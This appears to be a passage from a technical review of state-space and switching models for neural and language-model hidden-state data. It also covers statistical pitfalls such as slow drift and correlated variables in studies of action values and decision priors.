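Adding dimensions nearly always improves the fit to training data, so researchers choose the number by testing how well the model predicts data left out of the fit. Sani and colleagues tried powers of two up to 128 and took the smallest number that reached peak decoding on held-out parts of the training data. When they also wanted to predict neural activity, they found the best number for each goal and used the larger. In another test, used in the Neural Latents Benchmark, the model predicts the activity of held-out neurons from the activity of the rest. A model that has only fitted the noise in the visible neurons will do poorly.

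The number of latent dimensions depends on the model as much as on the brain. A single circular variable, such as the day of the week, takes up two dimensions in a linear model. In Sani and colleagues' data, linear models with enough dimensions predicted neural activity about as well as nonlinear ones, but they predicted behaviour less well however many dimensions they had. A small latent state therefore does not show that the population encodes only a few variables, and a small state fitted without labels may omit relevance.

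Smoothing the spikes can also inflate the accuracy of neural predictions. With 16 dimensions, BRAID predicted neural activity in the next time bin with a correlation of 0.56 when the spikes were smoothed and 0.29 when they weren't. Its correlation for predicted behaviour barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.78. Smoothing makes neural activity easier to predict by removing noise, but it also spreads each spike across neighbouring bins. Sani and colleagues therefore compared DPAD with a naive forecast based only on the smoothness of the activity, and DPAD did significantly better.

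Even an excellent forecast does not show which mechanism produced the data. Sani and colleagues point out that a model with linear dynamics and a nonlinear readout can be rewritten with extra latent states and nonlinear dynamics without changing its predictions. They prefer the simpler version because it needs less data to learn. For relevance, the similar choice might be between a population that computes which stimulus matters and one that passes both stimuli to a later, context-dependent readout. Recordings from the later area could help distinguish the two, but a better fit to the first area may not.

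## State-space models that switch between regimes

Many relevance variables have only a few values and can change abruptly. In Mante and colleagues' experiment, a cue determined whether colour or motion was relevant, and this could change from one trial to the next. A linear state-space model blurs these abrupt changes. A switching model adds a discrete regime, an unobserved label that selects which of several linear models applies at each time step.

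### The switching linear model

Let s(t) be the regime at time t, a number from 1 to K. The next regime depends only on the present one:

P(s(t) = j | s(t−1) = i) = Tᵢⱼ

The regime determines how the latent state x moves. If s(t) = k,

x(t) = Aₖ x(t−1) + bₖ + wₖ(t)
y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Each regime has its own matrix Aₖ, constant bₖ and noise covariance, but regimes often share the same C. In the dots experiment, one regime might preserve colour-related activity and let motion-related activity decay, and another might do the reverse. The diagonal of the transition matrix T contains the probability that each regime continues at the next step. A regime that continues with probability 0.95 lasts 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps on average.

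Suppose for now that x is known and only the regimes are not. The forward-backward algorithm then finds their probabilities exactly. Its forward pass computes

α(t,k) = p(x(t) | s(t) = k, x(t−1)) · Σᵢ α(t−1,i) Tᵢₖ

The sum covers all the ways of arriving in regime k, and the first factor measures how well the dynamics of regime k predict the step that x took. The backward pass computes β(t,k), the probability density of the recording after time t given regime k at time t. The product α(t,k) β(t,k), rescaled to sum to one over the regimes, is the probability of regime k at time t given the whole recording.

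Suppose a system has two regimes, each of which continues to the next step with probability 0.95. The system is known to start in regime 1, and the observations at the next three steps are each five times as likely under regime 2. After the first observation, the forward pass gives regime 2 a probability of only 0.21, because switches are rare. The probability rises to 0.61 after the second observation and 0.88 after the third. The backward pass then raises the probability for the first step from 0.21 to 0.72, because the later observations are evidence that the system had already switched by then.

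Expectation-maximisation fits the parameters by alternately computing these probabilities and re-estimating the parameters from them. It estimates Aₖ and bₖ by regression over all time steps, with each step weighted by its probability of being in regime k, and estimates T from the expected number of transitions.

If x is also unknown, exact inference is intractable because each possible sequence of regimes requires its own Kalman filter, and four regimes over 50 time steps allow 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) sequences. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as alternating between sampling x with the regimes fixed and sampling the regimes with x fixed.

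### How many regimes?

More regimes always allow a better fit to the training data. Researchers often choose K by minimising the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 log L + n log N

where L is the likelihood, n the number of parameters and N the number of observations. The result depends on how much data there is. With a two-dimensional state, a third regime adds 13 parameters: nine for its dynamics and noise, and four transition probabilities. Suppose it improves the log-likelihood by 0.01 per observation. With 1,000 observations the total improvement is 10, well short of the 45 that the criterion demands. With 10,000 observations the improvement is 100, and the demand has risen only to 60. The same system therefore seems to have two regimes in a short recording and three in a long one.

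### Switches that depend on the state

In the standard model, the probability of a switch does not depend on x. This is unrealistic if, for example, an animal changes its strategy once it has collected enough evidence that the old one has stopped working. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, let the probabilities of the next regime depend on the current state through a logistic regression. With two regimes,

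P(s(t+1) = 1 | s(t) = k, x(t)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rₖ·x(t) + cₖ)))

The constant cₖ serves the same purpose as the transition matrix, and the weights rₖ make the switch more or less likely in different parts of the state space. For more than two regimes, the model uses a series of these yes-or-no choices, each with a flat boundary.

Linderman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point that circles an oval track, with different dynamics in each of four regions. The recurrent model recovered the track and the regions from 10,000 time steps of ten noisy signals. It could also generate new laps, which a standard switching model could not do because it switched at random times, regardless of the point's position.

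They also fitted the recurrent model to the Lorenz attractor, a nonlinear system with smooth dynamics and no discrete regimes. The model approximated the system well, but the regimes it inferred were just regions where the dynamics are roughly linear. Finding regimes in a brain or network is therefore weak evidence that it contains a discrete variable.

### Do decisions step or ramp?

Neuroscientists have argued for a decade over whether a neural signal changes gradually or in steps. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many neurons in its parietal cortex rises steadily before the choice. The usual explanation is that these neurons accumulate evidence. But an average can ramp even if no single trial does. Suppose that the rate jumps from r₀ to r₁ at a random time, and that F(t) is the probability that the jump has happened by time t. The average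 rate is then

r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) F(t)

If the jumps are spread evenly over a second, this is a straight line.

Variation between trials can help distinguish a gradual ramp in firing rate from a sudden step. Suppose the rate rises from 10 to 50 spikes per second. Halfway through, the average across trials is 30 in either case, so a 100-millisecond window contains three spikes on average. If every trial follows the same ramp and the spikes are Poisson, the variance of the count is also 3. If the rate steps up instead, about half the trials have already switched and have an expected count of 5, while the rest have an expected count of 1, which adds 4 to the variance. But a ramp that varies between trials also adds variance, so researchers have to fit complete models of both processes and compare them.

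In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) compared a ramping model and a stepping model of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk until it hits an upper bound, with a steady drift that depends on the strength of the visual motion. The stepping model is a simple switching model with three regimes, each with a constant firing rate. The rate starts at a neutral level and jumps once, up or down, at a random time. Motion strength affects both the direction and the timing of the jump.

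The stepping model described about three-quarters of the choice-selective neurons better than the other model did. Neither fit used the monkey's choices, but the inferred steps carried more information about the choice than spike counts did.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, objected that discrete steps do not fit the results of other experiments. When monkeys can answer as soon as they are ready, LIP activity on slow trials does not stay neutral until just before the answer. When the evidence arrives as a sequence of shapes, the neurons respond to each shape in proportion to its weight. If many neurons had already stepped, late shapes would have less effect, but their effect is not smaller. They also questioned whether the monkeys in the original study had been accumulating evidence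 for most of the period analysed. Depending on how one explains the monkeys' accuracy, the monkeys may have used as little as 70 milliseconds of the motion.

In their response, Latimer and colleagues wrote that these points concerned conclusions they had not drawn. They had claimed that one of two models described the spikes better than the other. This is a fair defence, but it narrows the result, since one model can fit better than another just because the other fits poorly.

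Later work suggests that this was part of the reason. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause*, pointed out that the ramping model had no lower bound on the firing rate, and argued that a revised version fit about half the neurons better. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons during decision-making*, extended the models and compared them directly. The stepping model still did better when the models allowed for non-Poisson spiking. But when they gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a firing rate that levels off at high values, it accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model did.

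For many neurons, though, the random walk in the improved ramping model was very noisy. A walk with enough noise can cross most of its range in a few time steps, which looks much like a jump. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that ramping and stepping dynamics may be less distinct than their names imply.

All these comparisons used one neuron at a time. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded many LIP neurons simultaneously. The journal's editors were convinced by the evidence that the population follows a gradually drifting decision variable on single trials. Individual neurons could still step. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that a population can ramp while its neurons step, if they step at different times.

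### Letting the data choose the dynamics

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, criticise the practice of comparing a few models chosen in advance, since none of them may be right. They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex of two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green, and answered when ready. Their model has a single decision variable x, which moves according to

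dx/dt = −D Φ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here ξ is white noise, D sets its strength, and Φ is a potential, a landscape where x tends to roll downhill. A straight slope produces a noisy ramp. Separate valleys produce something like steps, because x stays in one valley until the noise carries it over a barrier into another. The researchers estimated Φ from the spikes instead of choosing between these shapes.

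They also estimated a tuning function fᵢ(x) for each neuron, which gives its firing rate at every value of x. Some neurons in this area ramp on average, while others rise and fall in complicated ways. With a separate tuning function for each neuron, the same x can account for both. In such a flexible model, changes in the tuning functions could compensate for changes in the potential. Requiring the noise to have the same strength at every x largely prevents this, because stretching part of the x axis would also stretch the noise there.

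The researchers first fitted each of the 216 neurons separately, and the fit converged for 184. The potentials were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.86 in one monkey and 0.88 in the other. They had a nearly straight slope towards the correct choice and a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Easy checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier. Fitting populations showed that the neurons encoded the same decision variable, which predicted the monkey's choice.

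The inferred landscape matches neither of the original models. Correct decisions resemble ramps, but errors require x to cross a barrier, as in a switching system. Comparing only a pure ramp with a pure step could not have revealed this. The new method also has restrictions, such as a single latent dimension, and its results come from premotor cortex, so they do not settle the dispute about LIP.

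The average code for a relevance variable such as context can also change gradually after a cue because the animal switches abruptly at a different moment on each trial. If a switching model outperforms a linear one, that does not establish abrupt switching unless the comparison also includes a good model of gradual change.

### A slow state in the mouse hypothalamus

Switching models can also reveal variables that change slowly. For example, Nair and colleagues (*Cell*, 2023) imaged neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, an area that controls aggression, while male mice encountered intruders. They fitted a recurrent switching model to the activity without labels for the mice's behavior.

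One dimension of the latent state had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of at least 0.998 at ten samples per second. Activity along this dimension persists long after activity in other directions has decayed. Nair and colleagues call this an approximate line attractor. Position along the line increased as the encounter escalated towards attack, and mice with a longer time constant were more aggressive. The researchers found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area during mating.

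An aggressive state is like a relevance variable because it changes how the animal responds to the same intruder. But the recordings alone do not show that the hypothalamus maintains this state. The intruder stays in the cage, so the slow dimension may reflect only the intruder's smell and movements.

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Vinograd and colleagues tested the model by stimulating chosen neurons. The mouse's head had to be held still for this, so they let it watch other mice fight, and the same kind of line attractor appeared. They used the fitted model to identify the neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension, then activated selected cells with light while imaging the population.

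If the circuit has a line attractor, a pulse that moves activity along the line should have a lasting effect, and further pulses should add to it. The effect of a pulse that moves activity away from the line should fade quickly. Both predictions were correct. Stimulating single cells also showed that the neurons contributing to the line were selectively connected, and more strongly in mice whose line attractor was more stable.

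Vinograd and colleagues controlled the pulses, so a continuing stimulus cannot easily explain why the pulses' effects lasted and added up. This is much stronger evidence about the dynamics than the fit to the recordings. But the mice's heads were fixed, so they could not attack, and the experiment did not test whether moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

### Regimes in language-model reasoning

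In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) applied a switching model to language models working through problems. They recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps across eight models. They then reduced each hidden state to its 40 largest principal components, which capture about half the variance. A regime's dynamics and noise have 2,460 parameters in 40 dimensions, but would have more than six million in the 2,048 dimensions of a small language model.

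A single linear model predicted the next hidden state with an R² of 0.51, and a switching model with four regimes reached 0.68. In a separate comparison on held-out data, the full model scored 0.74, and a one-regime model with the same 40 dimensions scored 0.58. The second comparison is the better test of switching because only the number of regimes differs.

Both comparisons may unfairly favour the switching model, though. It needs the probability of each regime to predict the next hidden state. Carson and Reisizadeh define this probability using only the sentences so far, but say that they compute it with the forward-backward algorithm, whose backward pass also uses later sentences. A prediction that relies on the backward pass therefore uses some information about the hidden state it is supposed to predict.

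Choosing the regime using the data being predicted can produce a high score from pure noise. Suppose we take independent draws from a standard normal distribution and assign positive draws to regime 1 and negative draws to regime 2. The average draw is 0.80 in regime 1 and −0.80 in regime 2. Predicting each draw as its regime's average gives an R² of 0.64, although the next draw is unpredictable. The effect is smaller with many dimensions and few regimes, but only a score based on the forward pass alone would exclude it.

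Carson and Reisizadeh also compared the hidden states with an outside measure. They inserted misleading prompts into long chains of reasoning by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and asked at each step whether the model considered a false claim true. A switching model with three regimes predicted whether the language model would end up accepting the claim with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for a recurrent network. The regimes therefore seem to capture something about the language models' answers, at least where those answers change sharply.

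### Base models compared with reasoning models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to reason changes its regimes. They compared four base models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with versions trained for reasoning, using three sets of mathematical problems and one of general knowledge questions. They used CEBRA to map the hidden state at the end of each sentence to a low-dimensional space, treating neighbouring sentences as positive examples. They then fitted a switching linear model in that space and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

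The table gives their averages over the four sets of problems. The effective number of regimes gives less weight to rarely used regimes. Persistence is the share of sentences that are in the same regime as the previous sentence. "Distance from uniform" measures how far the rows of T are from giving every regime the same probability. The last column is calculated from the first two measures.

| Model | Effective regimes | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Persistence − 1/regimes |
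|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

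Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only in Llama-8B and, to a lesser extent, in the 32-billion-parameter pair. It fell when Harrasse and colleagues did their own training of Llama-8B on reasoning traces. They consider the distance from uniform the most consistent evidence because it rose in all four pairs, and they interpret this rise as a more differentiated pattern of transitions.

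The last column suggests a simpler explanation. If a regime continues with probability p, and every other regime follows it with a probability below 1/K, the distance of its row from uniform is exactly p − 1/K, regardless of which other regime tends to come next. This formula reproduces all eight values to within 0.02, so the measure gives almost no information beyond persistence and the number of regimes.

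The number of regimes depends on the amount of data, because BIC allows more regimes when there are more observations. Reasoning models usually write longer traces than base models, and none of the four controls that Harrasse and colleagues ran equalized trace length between the two versions.

One control fitted five regimes to each model and used only problems that both the base and reasoning versions had solved. In this control, persistence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.71 for the base version of Qwen-14B and 0.90 for the reasoning version. With the number of regimes chosen by BIC and all problems included, the base version had the higher persistence, 0.81 against 0.75. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a state-space model with too many regimes can split one regime into copies, which lowers persistence without changing the fit. Fitting five regimes to a base model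 that needs only three may therefore lower its measured persistence.

Another control replaced CEBRA's pairs of neighbouring sentences with random pairs from the same trace. Persistence remained higher in the reasoning version in all 12 combinations of model and problem set tested, so CEBRA's bias towards smoothness does not explain the difference. The bias did affect the size of the result. For the base version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, persistence dropped from 0.74 to 0.50 with random pairs.

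### Shuffled sentences and permuted labels

Harrasse and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the switching model. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, the average stay in a regime fell from 2.16 to 1.32 sentences in the base version and from 6.12 to 2.14 in the reasoning version. With the sentences in their original order, the switching model predicted the next step slightly better than a single linear model (R² gains of 0.04 to 0.12 in the cases they tabulate), but after shuffling it predicted worse.

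The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences. But shuffling destroys every kind of continuity, including a gradual change of topic. Simulating traces with the single linear model would give a stricter null distribution, because those traces would change as smoothly as the real ones but contain no regimes. In all six comparisons in the same table, switching gave a larger gain for the base version than for the reasoning version. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models have richer regimes.

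In the label-permutation test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted dynamics but randomly reassigned them to the regimes. If regimes 1 and 2 swap labels, the state-space model applies A₂ and b₂ wherever it had inferred regime 1. Predictions became much worse in every model and problem set, especially in late layers. The researchers describe the test as a causal intervention and take the result to show that the regimes are functionally meaningful.

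The test changes the switching model but not the language model. It shows that the fitted regimes have different dynamics and that the labels match them to the right sentences. A drop in R² is almost inevitable, because the fitting procedure chose the labels to make the dynamics fit. The drop would occur even in the example with pure noise, where exchanging the predictions for positive and negative draws lowers R² from 0.64 to −1.91, although the data contain neither dynamics nor regimes. Testing whether the language model uses a regime requires changing its hidden states and observing what it writes.

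### Changing the course of the reasoning

Harrasse and colleagues also did this. While a base model was writing, they read its hidden state every 20 tokens and found the nearest regime of the reasoning model. They then pushed the hidden state in the direction the reasoning model's dynamics predicted for the most likely next regime. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the intervention, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of 50 such problems from GSM8K at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46% of 30. On the other sets of problems, the models solved between 22 and 33%.

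The comparison figure of zero is misleading, because the researchers selected problems that the model had failed to solve in its first eight attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, but a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without any help. The study reports no second round of attempts without the intervention, so the size of the effect is unknown.

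It also doesn't report a control with pushes of the same size in random directions. This control matters because the method rescales each push to a fixed length, however small the predicted change. Since regimes usually persist, the most likely next regime will mostly be the current one. The intervention may therefore do little to transfer the reasoning model's transitions, even if it helps.

The regimes may still be useful for selecting answers. Harrasse and colleagues let a model begin four solutions, stopped each at a quarter of its allowed length, scored them and continued only the most promising one. The score depended partly on how much time a solution had spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. They compared this procedure, combined with some restarts, with self-consistency, which generates several complete solutions and chooses the most common answer. Their procedure was more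 accurate in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.5 percentage points on average, but many of the individual gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The score also included other measures, so one would need to test a version without the regimes to determine how much they contribute.

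## False findings from drift, correlated variables and untrained networks

When Hajnal and colleagues decoded task context from the mouse visual cortex, shuffling the labels could not rule out slow drift as an explanation for the result. The same problem arises whenever a variable keeps its value for many trials, as relevance often does. Even without drift, a decoder can score well when relevance itself is not represented. The neurons may follow a variable correlated with relevance, such as the coming choice, and an artificial network may only be passing on information from its input.

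### Why slow signals correlate by chance

Let x(t) be a neuron's activity on trial t and y(t) a task variable that has nothing to do with it. Suppose that both have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that each value is a fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise (a first-order autoregressive series):

x(t) = a x(t−1) + noise
y(t) = b y(t−1) + noise

The correlation between x and y in a recording of n trials is roughly the average of the products x(t)y(t). The expected value of each product is zero. But products from trials k steps apart have a correlation of (ab)ᵏ, so a run of positive products tends to continue. The variance of the average is therefore approximately

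(1/n) · [1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + …] = (1/n) · (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

With independent trials it would be 1/n. The n trials are thus worth only as much as

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent ones, which is the effective sample size. For n = 400 and a = b = 0.95 it is about 20. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. A conventional test at the 5% level counts any correlation beyond ±0.098 as significant, so about two-thirds of unrelated pairs would pass.

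More trials do not solve the problem, because doubling n doubles the effective sample size but also lowers the threshold, so two-thirds still pass. Using a variable whose values are uncorrelated from trial to trial does help. If b is zero, the effective sample size is n, however much the neuron drifts.

Drift can cause false findings even when the correlation between neighbouring trials is low. Suppose that drift with a = 0.95 accounts for a fifth of the variance in a neuron's spike count, and the rest is independent noise. Neighbouring trials then have a correlation of only 0.19, but 400 trials are equivalent to about 85 independent ones, and 37% of such neurons would pass the conventional test.

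### The dispute over action values

An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action. Many studies had reported that some neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from reward, encode action values. Several prominent studies put the share at 10 to 40%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that drift alone could produce such numbers.

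Researchers cannot observe action values, so they estimate them from behaviour. In the usual model, an animal that takes action i and receives reward R (1 or 0) updates its value for that action,

Qᵢ(t+1) = Qᵢ(t) + α(R(t) − Qᵢ(t))

and leaves the other value unchanged. The researchers then regress each neuron's spike count on Q₁ and Q₂, and classify the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients is significant. With a learning rate α of 0.1, as in the simulations, the values change slowly.

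Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated sessions of about 174 trials, divided into four blocks with different reward probabilities. They paired these sessions with simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task. The standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with just under 10% expected by chance. It also classified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value as action-value neurons.

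The researchers got similar results when they paired recordings from real neurons with simulated action values from unrelated sessions. The analysis classified as "action-value neurons" 36% of the neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% of those from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

To avoid these false findings, the researchers tested whether a neuron follows the action values of its own session more closely than those of other sessions. This reduced the share of random-walk neurons misclassified as action-value neurons to the chance level. They then applied the test to 214 neurons from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, two parts of the basal ganglia where an earlier study had reported action values. At a threshold of p < 0.01, the standard analysis classified 32% as action-value neurons, while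 the new test classified 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance. However, the new test detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that truly encoded an action value, so it could have missed a weak signal in the recordings.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. Two of their four tests replace the behaviour, either with that of other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done, or with sessions simulated from a learning model. The other two replace the neural activity. They split a neuron's spike counts into slow and fast waves, keep the size of each wave and randomise its timing, so the surrogate neuron drifts as much as the real one but at different times.

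On simulated neurons with no action-value signal, a conventional t-test gave more than 10% false positives instead of the intended 5%, while all four surrogate tests gave about 5%. On the real recordings, three of the surrogate tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, which used other sessions, found somewhat fewer, but still a significant share in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

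Shin and colleagues think this last test is too strict for their data. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the action values of one session often resembled those of another or their mirror image. A neuron that follows action values will then also fit action values from other sessions, which raises the threshold it has to pass. This makes the test miss real signals but does not create false ones, so the areas that passed have the best evidence of action-value signals, and failing is only weak evidence that an area lacks them.

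The two groups also disagree about a popular correction, which adds the neuron's spike counts on previous trials to the regression. It reduced false positives to the chance level in Shin and colleagues' simulations, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that it failed. This is probably because the two groups simulated different kinds of neurons. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between firing rates ten trials apart is only about 0.11, whereas the random walks used by Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein never return to a fixed level. Shin and colleagues chose their neurons to match the correlation between neighbouring trials in the real recordings, which averaged 0.19, but the calculation above shows that this correlation is a poor guide to slower drift.

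Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all the action-value signals in Shin and colleagues' data, but it is still enough to explain those in the recordings that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed.

### When the neuron encodes something else

A neuron can pass every test for drift and still encode a different variable. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed this with a simulated learner that has no action values. It stores a single number W, from which it computes the probability of choosing action 1:

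P = 1 / (1 + exp(−W))

After each trial, W changes by α(2R − 1)(c − P), where c is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The chosen action becomes more likely after a reward and less likely otherwise. A researcher can still fit the action-value model to this learner's choices and get plausible estimates of Q₁ and Q₂. P rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂, so a neuron that encodes P correlates with both.

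With noisy spike counts, however, only 14% of the simulated choice-probability neurons had significant coefficients of opposite sign for both values. Another 38% had exactly one significant coefficient and were therefore misclassified as action-value neurons. To see why this is so common, suppose each test independently has a 40% chance of detecting the correlation. Then 16% of the neurons will have two significant coefficients and 48% will have exactly one. Those with exactly one are misclassified because the analysis treats a nonsignificant correlation as zero.

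Adding the animal's choice to the regression hardly helped, and 36% of the neurons still passed. Each choice is a single yes-or-no draw from P, so it is only a rough measure of P.

A better solution uses the sum and difference of the two values, because

Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

If two action values have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A choice-probability neuron should then follow only the difference, a neuron that encodes the overall prospect of reward should follow only the sum, and an action-value neuron should follow both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose randomly mixing trials with four pairs of reward probabilities, each with its own colour cue. Once the animal has learned the probabilities, spike counts are regressed on them. Because the trial order is random, drift in firing should not follow the probabilities. In simulations, 32%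 of action-value neurons passed the tests for both sum and difference, compared with 5% of choice-probability neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

Shin and colleagues' rats also had four pairs of reward probabilities: 0.72 and 0.12, 0.63 and 0.21, and the same pairs reversed. Each pair adds up to 0.84, so the estimated sum of the action values could change only with the rat's recent choices and rewards. In every rat brain area recorded, neurons followed this sum more strongly than the difference between the action values. Their activity may therefore reflect recent success or motivation as much as a value computed for each action. Shin and colleagues conclude that the neurons mix several kinds of value signal. At most 23% of the action-value neurons in any area responded to action value alone.

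No experiment can exclude every alternative, because a neuron's activity might correlate with any combination of Q₁ and Q₂, or with their ratio, and each possibility requires its own test. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore suggest looking at the distribution of coefficients across the population instead of classifying single neurons.

### Separating relevance from what varies with it

Relevance is at least as hard to separate from correlated variables as action value is. Relevant stimuli tend to determine the animal's choice and lead to reward, and they can increase arousal and prompt movement. In text, relevant passages usually share a topic with the query.

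The best protection against correlated variables is a design that varies them independently. In the dots experiment, either context could require an eye movement to either side, so a probe cannot recover context by detecting the movement alone. Using two different cues for each context would also separate context from the cue's appearance. Arousal is harder to control, because one of the two judgements may be more difficult.

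For document relevance, the researcher can compare passages on the same topic. The TREC collection used by Bernardelle and colleagues includes grade 1 passages, which are on topic but don't answer the query. A probe trained and tested to separate these from passages with higher grades could not succeed just by detecting the topic.

Where the design leaves variables correlated, researchers can try to separate them statistically. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys between 0 and 8 drops of juice for holding their gaze still for several seconds. The size of the offer and the reward that the monkey could expect given its choice had a correlation of 0.54. Let p be the activity along a coding axis for variable A. The semi-partial correlation measures how p relates to the part of another variable,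 B, that A cannot explain:

(r(p,B) − r(p,A) r(A,B)) / √(1 − r(A,B)²)

If p correlates with A at 0.8, and A correlates with B at 0.54, then p will correlate with B at about 0.43 even if p contains nothing specific to B. The formula reduces that 0.43 to zero.

A residual analysis applies the same idea to decoding. The researcher predicts relevance from the confounding variables, subtracts the prediction, and tests whether the activity still predicts the remainder. This removes only the confounds the researcher has measured, and noisy measurements leave part of those in. Suppose a neuron follows only arousal, and pupil size measures arousal with as much noise as signal. Regressing relevance on pupil size then removes only half of the covariance between relevance and arousal, so the neuron can still predict the residual. If relevance itself causes a movement, however, subtracting what the movement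 predicts also removes part of the real signal.

### A mouse's expectations across 242 brain regions

Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, combined several of these controls on a large scale. Mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The probability that it would appear on the right switched between 0.2 and 0.8 without warning, every 20 to 100 trials. On some trials the pattern had zero contrast, so the mice had to guess from experience. They chose correctly on 58.7% of these trials, which shows that they had some estimate of the current probability.

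This expectation, the prior, resembles a relevance variable because it concerns a hidden state of the task and changes how the animal responds to the same stimulus. The researchers calculated the best possible estimate of the prior from the stimuli the mouse had seen so far, and used linear probes to decode this estimate from neural activity between 600 and 100 milliseconds before each stimulus. The prior changes slowly, and so do the recordings, partly because the electrodes can move in the brain.

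To find out how well drift alone would do, they used pseudosessions:

1. Decode the prior from the real recording and note the R² on held-out trials.

2. Generate 1,000 new sequences of blocks and stimuli with the same random procedure that produced the real session.

3. Calculate the ideal prior for each new sequence.

4. Decode each of these priors from the real recording, with the same method. The mouse never saw these stimuli, so any success must come from drift or chance.

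5. Call the real result significant if its R² exceeds the 95th percentile of the 1,000 scores. Subtract their median from the real R² to obtain a corrected R².

The test works because the real session is one more draw from the same random procedure. If the activity is unrelated to the stimuli, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores. Pseudosessions also compensate for a weakness in the cross-validation. Findling and colleagues picked test trials at random from the whole session, so most had training trials close by. This normally favours a probe that detects drift, but decoding of the simulated priors benefited in the same way.

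In one recording of 160 neurons from the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex, the correction lowered the R² from 0.35 to 0.28, so drift and chance would typically have produced an R² of about 0.07.

The researchers combined the p-values from all recordings of each region and found a significant result in 73 of 242 regions (30.2%). They did not correct this figure for the number of regions tested, and about 12 would be significant by chance. They then added calcium imaging of the surface of the cortex and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 1%. In this combined map, 58 regions (24.0%) were significant, ranging from early visual areas to motor areas.

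These percentages depend on the definition of the prior and the amount of data. In the electrical recordings, 19.4% of the regions were significant when the label was the true block probability, which the mice could not know, and 38.0% were significant when it was the log odds. Findling and colleagues estimate that a region needs about ten recordings to reach significance, but the median region had six, so the prior may be more widespread than the map shows.

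Movement is the most obvious alternative explanation, since a mouse that expects a stimulus on the right may already lean or look that way. The researchers tracked body parts, whisking and licking on video, and could decode the prior from these measurements in 65 of 171 sessions. They therefore subtracted the prior predicted from the video and decoded the residual from the neurons. Across 806 recordings of single regions, the R² for the residual correlated with the R² for the full prior at 0.89. A similar analysis of eye position in two early visual areas gave a correlation of 0.80.

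Findling and colleagues reasonably conclude that the movements they measured cannot fully explain the signal, but the correlations do not show how much of the signal remains after subtracting the video prediction. If the subtraction had halved every R², the values before and after it would still have been perfectly correlated.

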